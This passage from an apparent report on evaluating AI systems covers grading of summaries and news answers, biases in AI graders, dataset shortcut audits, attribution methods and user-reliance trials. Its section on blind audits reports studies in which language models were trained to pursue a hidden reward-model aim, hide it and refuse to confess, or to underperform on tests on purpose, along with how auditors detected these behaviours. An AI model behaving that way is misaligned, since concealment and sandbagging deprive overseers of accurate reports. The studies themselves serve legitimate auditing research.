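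Peters and Chin-Yee propose, among other remedies, that developers add a hidden instruction to report findings in the past tense. This would improve the score, but readers may not take "the drug was effective" much more narrowly than "the drug is effective". A grader checking this remedy should also look at whether it restores the doses, durations and patient groups to the answers.

### Sources and context in news answers

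News answers raise a further problem, because the assistant chooses its own sources. The largest study of this kind is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Then 271 of their journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

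They graded five things:

- Accuracy, including the wording of direct quotations.
- Sourcing, meaning whether the cited source supports the claim.
- Whether the answer separates opinion from fact.
- Editorialising, meaning words that imply a judgement the cited source did not make.
- Context, meaning whether a non-expert would come away with a complete picture.

A problem counted as "significant" if it could materially affect the aspect being graded. For accuracy, this meant an error that could materially mislead the reader. At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers, and 81% had a problem of some size. Sourcing was the most common failure (31%), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%).

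The published counts also show how much the ranking of the assistants depends on what one grades. These are the shares of answers with a significant problem, leaving out the separate question about quotations:

| Assistant | Factual accuracy | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.9% | 23.6% | 10.0% |
| Copilot | 18.4% | 15.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini | 13.9% | 71.6% | 12.6% |
| Perplexity | 16.3% | 14.8% | 9.7% |

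Gemini had the fewest significant factual errors but by far the most sourcing failures, which include giving no direct source. Someone who checked only the facts might have ranked Gemini first, although its lead is not robust. When minor errors are included, all four assistants had factual problems in 45% to 51% of their answers.

A simple check of claims against sources would miss some of the faults. Copilot told a BBC tester who asked about bird flu that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. Another Copilot answer linked Elon Musk's resignation as a presidential adviser to the argument over whether he had made a Nazi salute, wrongly implying that one had caused the other. Graders therefore have to check the date of each source and the connections between claims, as well as the claims themselves.

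The study's overall rates are less certain than its size suggests. The broadcasters trained their journalists with worked examples, and project teams reviewed every significant problem the journalists reported. That review can remove unfounded complaints but can't find problems the journalists missed. The method description gives no kappa or other measure of agreement between graders, so we can't tell how far the rates depend on who did the grading. News organisations also compete with AI assistants for readers, which could have made the journalists stricter. Hiding the assistants' names keeps journalists from favouring one assistant over another, but not from grading all of them too strictly.

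The BBC had graded the same four assistants about six months earlier, and the share of answers it graded as having a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%. Chance is unlikely to explain that drop, given 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. But the BBC had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so they probably covered fewer fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. The first round also used paid versions of some products. Accuracy problems alone fell from 31% to 25%, a drop small enough to be due to chance.

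A smaller British test from 2026 found similar faults in newer systems. According to the Turkish news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, from TRT Haber, the fact-checking organisation Full Fact put 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July. The answers were usually correct, and the chatbots resisted well-established false claims. But Full Fact's chief executive said the answers were often incomplete, short of context or poorly sourced, and sounded equally confident whether they were right or out of date.

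A grader may have to redo the working behind an answer. For example, when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to and including 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. Both figures were real and the subtraction was correct, but the result, 12,210, was wrong because it included the people who arrived on 1 August.

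In a separate trial, Full Fact's reporters asked several chatbots about false claims they were about to debunk, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Because the reporters chose claims that were already misleading people, the results show what kinds of mistake occur but not how often ordinary users would encounter them.

### AI graders as measuring instruments

Grading by hand is slow. If each of Peters and Chin-Yee's 4,900 summaries took five minutes to grade, two raters grading all of them would need more than 800 hours between them. Products can also change before the results come out. By the time the EBU and BBC published their results in October 2025, the free version of ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to a version of GPT-5. Many testers therefore have another language model grade the answers, using the source and a set of rules.

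An AI grader can have systematic distortions of its own. Three familiar ones are preferences for answers in a particular position, for longer answers, and for text in the grader's own style. The size of these distortions can depend on the model, the instructions and the material, so measuring them on the answers being graded is better than relying on a figure from another study.

Position is the easiest to test. The tester has the grader compare each pair of answers twice, swapping the order. Suppose it compares 200 pairs from System A and System B, with these results:

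| Grader's choice over the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| A both times | 90 |
| B both times | 60 |
| Whichever came first | 40 |
| Whichever came second | 10 |

If the tester had always shown A first, A would have won 130 of the 200 comparisons, or 65%. If the tester had always shown B first, A would have won 100, or 50%. The order alone changes A's win rate by 15 percentage points. Averaging the two orders gives A 57.5%, which cancels the preference for position but doesn't correct for length or style.

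To check whether a grader favors long answers, the tester can pad an answer with sentences that repeat what it already contains. A grader that scores the padded version higher is rewarding length. Comparing the scores of long and short answers wouldn't establish this, because the longer answers may be more complete. It also helps to delete an important caveat and check that the score drops, because a grader that ignores length may also ignore omissions.

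A grading model's preference for its own style is harder to isolate, because a model that gives its own answers the highest marks may simply have written the best ones. The tester needs anchor items, which are answers that people have already graded carefully. Suppose the model gives its own answers an average of 8.2 out of 10 where people gave 7.4, and gives other systems' answers 7.3 where people gave 7.1. Its marks are 0.8 points above the human grades for its own answers and 0.2 points above them for the others. The 0.6-point difference is the estimate of self-preference.

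If the tester includes the same anchor items in every batch, a change in their scores also reveals that the grader has changed, perhaps because its provider updated the model. Dell and Rambachan point out that providers often retire commercial models, which can make an AI-based measurement impossible to repeat. The tester can use the anchors to compare the replacement with the old grader if both are still available or if the old grader's scores were kept.

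Another check is to add a second grading model from a different developer. If the two graders rank the systems differently, and each puts its own developer's model first, neither ranking is reliable. Agreement between the graders is less informative, because models often make the same mistakes.

Grading instructions are another source of error. Dell and Rambachan note that AI makes it easy to draft many plausible definitions of the same concept, with slightly different boundaries. One set of rules might count the present tense as overgeneralisation while another doesn't, and a developer could pick whichever favours its product. Testers should set the rules before they see the results, as Peters and Chin-Yee did by registering theirs in advance.

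### Combining human and automated grading

People are not necessarily better graders. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that human raters may have contributed to overgeneralisation by scoring confident, widely applicable answers higher during training. They also cite an earlier study of clinical texts in which the best AI summaries beat human ones on completeness and correctness. The two studies used different documents, so they don't directly conflict. General quality ratings also measure something different from a count of lost qualifications, since a reader could call a summary correct without noticing that it left out "over 26 weeks".

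Narrow questions with written rules therefore matter for both kinds of grader. A preference for polished prose is less likely to affect the answer to "Does the summary state how long the trial lasted?" than the answer to "How accurate is this summary?", and two people are more likely to agree on the first question.

Automated grading is best suited to repetitive work, such as splitting answers into claims and finding the matching source passages. Its main danger is that the grader may share a blind spot with the system under test. If a model tends to give patients' age little weight when it writes a summary, a similar model may do the same when it grades one. Human graders have their own blind spots, but an expert who works from the full source is less likely to share the system's.

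If experts review only the answers that an AI grader flags, they will find its false alarms but not the faults it missed. Suppose the grader checks 5,000 summaries and flags 1,000. If experts also grade a random 200 of the 4,000 that passed and find faults in 10, the grader probably missed about 200 faulty summaries in total, with a plausible range of roughly 110 to 360. If they grade random samples of both the flagged and passed summaries, and weight each sample by the size of its group, they can also correct the overall fault rate with the validated-subsample method.

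The anchor items can't replace those random samples. Testers usually choose anchors because they are clear, difficult or typical of a known fault, so the grader's error rate on them may differ greatly from its rate on ordinary summaries.

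## Inspecting training data and models, and tests with planted distortions

A tester who has only a system's outputs can find a distortion without learning its source. Access to the training data lets the tester look for problems before anyone trains a model, and access to the model itself lets the tester examine what its answers depend on. Either inspection can miss a fault or report one that isn't there, so researchers have started to test these inspections by planting a fault in a dataset or model and checking whether anyone finds it.

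### Auditing a dataset

A feature can become a shortcut only if it helps to predict the label and a model can detect it in the input. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration based an audit called G-AUDIT on these two conditions. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age or the year of the image, the audit computes utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how well a model can work out the attribute from the input alone.

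Utility is what information theorists call mutual information:

utility = H(label) − H(label, given the attribute)

H is the uncertainty in bits, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible value. Suppose 1,000 skin images come equally from two clinics. In Clinic 1, 80% of the lesions are malignant, and in Clinic 2, 20%. Half of all the lesions are malignant, so without knowing the clinic the uncertainty is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing the clinic reduces it to 0.72 bits, which gives the clinic a utility of 0.28. A model that ignored the lesion and guessed from the clinic alone would be 80% accurate. (G-AUDIT also adjusts for the agreement that chance would produce.)

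To measure detectability, the auditors train a separate model to predict the attribute from the image and test it on held-out images. Where the disease affects how the image looks, they train one such model on the malignant images and another on the benign ones. If cancer is more common at one clinic, a single model trained on both could predict the clinic from signs of cancer, even if the clinic itself left no trace in the image.

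Drenkow and colleagues applied the audit to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, leaving out those with incomplete records:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

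An image's height has no bearing on whether a lesion is cancerous, but it can indicate the type of camera or the clinic. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, yet a model could still predict the original height.

A utility of only 0.05 would correspond to malignancy rates of about 63% and 37% in the two-clinic example. To measure how much such a shortcut could hurt performance, the researchers stamped an artificial mark on the images and varied how closely it followed the label. They trained a model on each version and tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. At utilities like those of year and image size, the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the camera used would rarely suggest the wrong label for every image in practice.

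The zero for skin colour means only that skin colour did not help to predict malignancy in these images, so the dataset could still have a racial distortion. A collection with very few dark-skinned patients could produce the same zero, and a model trained on it could miss melanomas in such patients.

The audit also works on text and tables. Drenkow and colleagues used it on hospital notes that annotators had checked for stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But in this dataset the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were all women, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A model that used specialty as a shortcut could therefore treat these groups differently, and a check limited to race and sex might not show why.

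In intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. A missing value may reflect how a hospital orders tests more than how ill the patient is. A clinician has to decide whether the missing value is a fair clue or an accident of record-keeping, because the two numbers would be the same either way.

The audit's largest limitation is that it covers only recorded attributes. Nobody had recorded the chest drains in the pneumothorax images until a radiologist noticed the pattern, so the audit could not have ranked them before then, although Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found them automatically.

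Software can fill in some missing records. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, a free set of tools that summarises a large X-ray collection and picks out a subset for people to check. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses detectors that each respond to one kind of shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast, and that have first passed a certification test. If the sharpness detector separates COVID-19 X-rays from the others with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, sharpness is a shortcut in that dataset. COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, had both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts. Three collections curated by medical professionals had neither, though they may have contained other shortcuts for which there was no detector.

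### What SHAP, LIME and heat maps compute

A dataset audit finds shortcuts that a model could learn. Testers often use feature attribution to check whether a trained model has learned one. This method scores each part of an input by its contribution to the output.

SHAP borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Suppose an X-ray model estimates the risk of pneumonia from two features, a shadow on the lung and the mark of a portable scanner:

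| Features present | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Shadow only | 30% |
| Scanner mark only | 60% |
| Both | 90% |

Adding the shadow raises the estimate by 20 points if it comes first and by 30 if it comes after the mark, an average of 25. Adding the mark raises the estimate by 50 points if it comes first and by 60 if it comes second, an average of 55. The two averages add up to 80 points, which is the difference between the estimate with both features and the estimate with neither. A reviewer would conclude that this model relies more than twice as heavily on the scanner mark as on the shadow.

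With many features there are too many orders to try them all, so the software samples or approximates them. It also needs a way to represent an "absent" feature. Usually it fills in values from other cases, which can create combinations that no real patient has. Different replacement values can also change the scores.

LIME explains one decision by making many altered copies of the input, for instance by greying out some patches of an image. It records the model's output for each copy and fits a simple weighted sum that roughly reproduces those outputs. Patches with large weights had the most influence on the outputs for that image and close variants of it, but the weights may not hold for a different image.

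Many heat maps start from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel became very slightly brighter or darker. The software colours the most influential pixels. SmoothGrad, a common variant, averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added. A heat map shows where the model is sensitive but not what it responds to there. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the model is responding to a shadow or to the contrast of the whole picture.

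As with a dataset audit, someone who knows medicine still has to judge whether a feature is proper.

### COVID-19 models that relied on shortcuts

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used heat maps on models built like several that other researchers had recently published. Those researchers had taken their COVID-19 X-rays from one source and the rest from another. In the reconstruction, 408 positive images came from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while 112,120 negative ones came from a single US centre. A model that learned only to tell the two sources apart would get every held-out case right. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) makes the general point that such a score often stays high all the way through model selection. (Clever Hans was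 a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.)

The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spanish hospitals. The team ruled out some other explanations. The same gap appeared with simpler models and in tests that counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

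Some heat maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted regions that radiologists don't normally use to look for COVID-19, such as image borders, arrows and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. These letters had a different style in each source.

In a paired-input test, the researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, and the models' predictions moved towards the source the new letter came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the picture raised the estimated odds of COVID-19, apparently because patients were positioned differently in the two sources. These edits are better evidence than the maps of what the models relied on.

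They trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and vice versa. The network altered the lungs in ways a radiologist would expect, so there was a real signal to learn, but it also often added or removed letters and annotations.

DeGrave and colleagues argue that a test at another hospital isn't enough to rule out shortcuts, because some shortcuts also work there. Their networks could detect a patient's sex, and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body, in both sets of images. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both sites, a model could improve its score at both by recognising men. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease. They measured the loss of half, but the step from half to a minority is an inference, since they did not measure how much of the remaining performance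 came from shortcuts that worked at both sites.

The paper recommends making explanation methods a prerequisite for clinical use, and draft European rules on medicines manufacturing now call for a similar review of features. However, DeGrave and colleagues had leads that a reviewer lacks when a model scores well everywhere. They knew from the fall in performance that something was wrong, and an earlier study of pneumonia had already found that models can learn from text on X-rays.

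### Planting a shortcut to test the explanations

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations of a model's predictions can reveal a shortcut when the user doesn't know which one to look for. They planted three shortcuts in training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. For example, in a task where the model estimated bone age from hand X-rays, they added the tag to the X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty.

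To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to untagged images that the model had not classified as pre-puberty and counted how many moved into that class. If more than 85% did, they treated the model as reliant on the tag. The healthy comparison was a model for which this figure stayed below 10% for all three shortcuts and every class.

The researchers then compared explanations from the two kinds of model. When they knew what they had planted and used images that contained it, heat maps revealed the tag and the stripes. The maps were less effective for the blur, which has no outline to highlight. When the images did not contain the shortcut, the explanations could not conclusively separate a model that relied on it from a healthy one, as expected, since a model cannot react to something that isn't there. The heat maps also gave false alarms, suggesting that healthy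 models depended on the tag.

In the second part of the study, 200 people rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts but not the other. Some participants saw explanations in the form of heat maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw scores for named concepts such as "stripes". A control group saw only the predictions.

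No kind of explanation was effective for people who had not been warned. Among those who had, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible shortcuts. The task used dog breeds, and radiologists reading X-rays might notice more than these participants did. But the visible planted shortcuts were strong and simple, so the task was in some ways easy.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score any explanation method on how well it detects unknown shortcuts and argues, more hopefully, that some methods may be effective. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because an explanation can contain a trace of a shortcut without people recognising it.

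A later study, *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, found that heat maps barely changed when a little noise was added to the image, whether the prediction was right or wrong. This is another reason for caution, because reviewers sometimes trust a map more when it is stable in this way. The dataset had no verified outlines of the lesions, so the study could not check whether the highlighted areas were on the lesion.

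Feature attribution is therefore better at confirming a suspected distortion than at finding one, but a dataset audit can suggest what to check. If G-AUDIT ranks the camera as the greatest shortcut risk, a reviewer can choose images from each camera, check whether the attribution maps highlight camera artifacts, and then edit those artifacts out to see whether the prediction changes.

### Why a validation method needs a detection rate

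Adebayo and colleagues had to plant the shortcuts themselves to be able to tell that the explanations had failed. Nobody knows the total number of natural faults, and a list of known ones doesn't provide it, because the list includes only faults that some method has already found.

Testers who plant distortions know how many there are, so they can measure what share of them an audit finds. If a tester plants 20 distortions and the audit finds 12, its detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. This rate is the sensitivity of the audit rather than of the system being audited.

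An audit's detection rate determines how much a clean report lowers the risk that a model is faulty. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models (20%) have a hidden distortion, and an audit never raises a false alarm. If it detects 58% of the faulty models, 884 models will get a clean report, and 84 of those (about 10%) will be faulty. If it detects 22%, 956 models will get a clean report, and 156 of those (about 16%) will be faulty, which is not much below the original 20%. A hospital that doesn't know the detection rate can't tell how much a clean report lowers the risk.

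### Blind audits of language models

In a blind audit, one group plants a fault in a model and another group has to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) and *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) both describe an early one that Marks and colleagues held in 2025. The planted fault was a hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues taught the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, such as chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong, and trained it to conceal its aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim.

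Three successes out of four is weak evidence, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 99% and all four teams examined the same model. The exercise is also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't search for it again.

Kocher and colleagues also describe an audit with a much worse result. Taylor and colleagues gave a team five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The team classified one of the five correctly, compared with the three it would have got right by calling every model harmless.

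AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the search as often as the researchers like. They planted 14 behaviours, several of which are distortions of the kind that accuracy tests miss:

- deferring to users who are wrong
- inventing citations on AI safety when asked for sources
- giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, an AI company
- leaning slightly towards Russia's interests in policy discussions.

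The researchers planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. At first the models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. One method rewarded evasive replies, and the other also penalised confessions. Combining 14 behaviours with two planting methods and two hiding methods produced 56 models. A separate check confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model did.

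The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if another language model judged at least one guess correct.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many prompts | 53.2% |
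| Completing a reply that the agent had started, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The first three tools below the baseline row need only the model's outputs. They bypass the ordinary chat format and use a wide range of prompts written by a helper model. Without the helper, they did no better than chat alone. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity sometimes improved on chat, but none matched the best of the other tools overall.

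These overall rates have the same weakness as an accuracy score, because they average over very different faults. The test conversations slightly reduced the overall success rate, but the agent identified deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with them, compared with 17 of 64 using chat alone. It identified a planted concern with animal welfare in 37 runs with the test conversations and 60 with chat alone. A validator who is mainly worried about sycophancy would therefore choose the test conversations, despite their lower overall rate.

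The agent rarely uncovered the favouritism towards Anthropic staff through chat, and no internal tool helped. But when it asked a model to write the user's side of the conversation, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue led the agent to run a paired-input test, comparing how the model treated staff from different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

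Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often ignored or misread useful evidence. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without a helper, the agent never used it. In other runs it misread what it found and diagnosed sycophancy when the planted behavior was a tendency to grow more and more enthusiastic. The attempt to make models more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. People might make fewer of these mistakes, but participants in the dog-breed study did not benefit from the explanations they were given.

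Three features of the design limit what we can conclude from the rates. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate, whereas Taylor and colleagues' audit included harmless models. The agent had ten guesses, so one that always listed flattery, sycophancy and political slant would sometimes be right by luck. The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and one of the results they highlight comes from one of those 12. In that result, an internal tool raised detection of a planted hostility to AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16.

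### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Developers often fine-tune an existing model. If the tester also has the earlier version, comparing the two may reveal what the fine-tuning added.

The Diff Mining method does this with logits, the scores that a language model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). For each token and each position in a text:

difference = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the earlier model

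The tester runs both models on ordinary text unrelated to the suspected fault. Kocher and colleagues recommend using 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions in each. At every position, the program lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then counts which tokens appear on the most lists. A model that has learned a lot about cakes may give "cake" a small boost everywhere, even in a text about football. The boost may be too small for the word ever to appear in an answer, but it shows up in the count.

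Kocher and colleagues tried this on a public copy of the model with 52 false beliefs. The top tokens included "chocolate", the names of several chemical elements and the programming language Kotlin, all of which match planted beliefs. In total, the researchers linked tokens to about a third of the 52 beliefs. The top tokens also depended on the choice of text. Spanish or multilingual texts brought out colour words, which matched a planted belief that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they contain such words.

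The researchers had the list of beliefs in front of them when they made these matches. "Chocolate" is a strong hint, but an auditor who saw only "math" would be unlikely to guess the planted belief that reward models like answers that reassure users that mathematics can be difficult. In a separate experiment on models fine-tuned on particular topics, an AI agent that did not know the answer described the training more accurately with the token list than without it. The list is therefore useful for deciding what to test next, and Kocher and colleagues recommend using it as one of the first steps in an audit.

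*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, 2024) applies a related idea to image and text classifiers. Its method, BEE, examines how training for a particular task shifts a general-purpose model's internal representations, and identifies concepts that the model has come to associate with a class although they aren't part of it. Unlike subgroup analysis, BEE can work even if the dataset has no counterexamples, such as a wolf without snow. Păduraru then confirms the finding by adding the suspected object to a picture, which in some examples changes the prediction to a class that isn't in the picture.

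Comparing versions can find only what changed, so it misses any distortion that both versions share. Diff Mining also requires both versions' scores for all possible next tokens, and customers of a commercial service often can't get these scores.

### Are planted flaws easier or harder to find than natural ones?

A detection rate for planted flaws is useful only if natural flaws are about as hard to find, and planted flaws may be easier. Researchers usually plant them through brief, narrow fine-tuning, and Kocher and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues arguing that models trained this way are unrealistically easy to detect. Natural flaws tend to emerge from a huge amount of varied training, which might leave a fainter trace.

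Kocher and colleagues checked this by diluting the planted material with up to two parts of ordinary text for each planted part. An older comparison method by Minder and colleagues became less effective as a result. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the older method at every level of dilution. The concern is therefore justified for at least one method, though a better method can reduce the problem.

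AuditBench provides the clearest evidence that the way a flaw is planted affects the result. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but in 22.2% on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from conversations and received the stricter training. The raw-text tool did best overall, and much of its lead came from models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6%. Asking such a model to continue a text is close to asking it to recite its training. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

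Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to conceal their flaws, which an ordinary sycophantic chatbot probably wasn't. Even so, the agent reliably found flattery and self-promotion through chat alone. The researchers also did not remove whatever natural quirks Llama already had, so an agent that found a real flaw instead of the planted one would have counted as a failure.

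These arguments don't fully offset each other, and comparing planted and natural flaws directly would require a set of natural flaws whose total number is known. Until such a set exists, failures are more informative than successes. A method that misses a flaw planted in the easiest way probably can't be relied on to find subtler ones, while a success may partly depend on how the flaw was planted. A validator can reduce the uncertainty by planting the distortions that matter most for the intended use, in more than one way and at several strengths, and by including untouched copies of the model to measure false alarms. For a tool that summarises discharge letters, the validator could train one version to drop side effects and another to drop them only for elderly patients, and include a third with no planted flaw.

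## Experiments with people who use the system

A discharge-letter tool that leaves out side effects would do less harm if family doctors noticed the gaps and looked up the missing information. A sound tool could also do harm if doctors misread its summaries. Tests of the tool alone can't show whether doctors do either, so researchers have to give the tool to people and compare their decisions with those of people who have a different version or none at all.

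### Accuracy alone and accuracy in use

A benchmark usually gives a model the whole question and all the answer options, but someone using a chatbot may type half the question or leave out a number. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured the difference this makes, using 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement. In the main study, 650 people recruited online each answered three questions alone and nine with the help of either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, earning a small bonus for each right answer. Each model also answered every question 50 times without a user.

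In the usual test, the model must reply with a single letter. Its scores differed from the accuracy of people using the same model by 21 percentage points on average. Letting the model answer in its own words reduced the difference to 10 points. In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone but worse than GPT-4o by itself. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone. Chang and colleagues explain that users made the questions more ambiguous but also caught some of the model's mistakes, and that Llama made more mistakes for users to catch than GPT-4o did.

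GPT-4o led Llama by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 5 to 9 points when people used them. The models' accuracy on a question was also a poor guide to users' accuracy, with a correlation of about 0.45. If users had matched the model, the correlation would have been at least 0.88. Both models are old now, but the study also made the task easier for participants by giving them a well-formed question to start from.

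Three randomised trials with doctors, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), show a similar gap. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. Trials from 2025 and 2026 did find improvements, but the doctors with AI still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised trials have used written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation, the doctor has to gather the facts as well as interpret them.

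Simulated users would be cheaper than real ones. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam cases. Talking to an ordinary simulated patient changed a model's accuracy by no more than 6 points, while simulated patients with cognitive biases reduced it markedly. This suggests testing whether real patients' biases also reduce accuracy, though the size of the effect may differ. Chang and colleagues found that their simulated user predicted real users' accuracy much better after they trained it on real conversations.

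### Whether reviewers notice a biased model

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice too readily. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would follow a deliberately biased model. The 457 participants judged the likely causes of patients' breathing failure from case histories and chest X-rays. They first saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three from a biased one. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

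About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps for this model highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. A careful reader therefore had a clue that something was wrong. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Predictions shown | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
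|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the lost points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. A moderate benefit is still possible, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave the clinicians about 4 points below their unaided accuracy.

These results also give a rough idea of how common a bias must be before it cancels the benefit of the AI. If a share q of patients triggers the bias and the rest get standard predictions, the net change without heat maps is

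2.9(1 − q) − 11.3q

This reaches zero when q is about 20%. On a ward where one patient in ten is over 80, the model would raise overall accuracy by about 1.5 points while making diagnoses much less accurate for patients over 80. A trial that reported only the average would appear successful.

*AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, adds that two thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Training might therefore help. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers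 had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

Graders who didn't know which group a doctor belonged to gave the error-free group an average of 84.9% and the other group 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

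The trial shows that flawed advice still affected doctors who had taken the course. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect. Every doctor also had access to ChatGPT, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8% when it was wrong, while the share for very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

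### Measuring reliance

A fall in users' accuracy combines how often the system is wrong with how people respond when it is. Two rates measure the response directly:

wrong-advice acceptance = right answers the user gave up after wrong advice / all cases where the user was right and the advice was wrong

right-advice rejection = wrong answers the user kept despite right advice / all cases where the user was wrong and the advice was right

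Both should be close to zero. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report the opposite percentages, the shares of cases in which doctors resisted wrong advice and adopted right advice. Their 46 doctors, nearly all of them dermatologists, answered 16 questions each. They then saw the answer and citations from CORA, an AI system that searches medical literature, and could change their minds. Converted to the two rates above, the results were:

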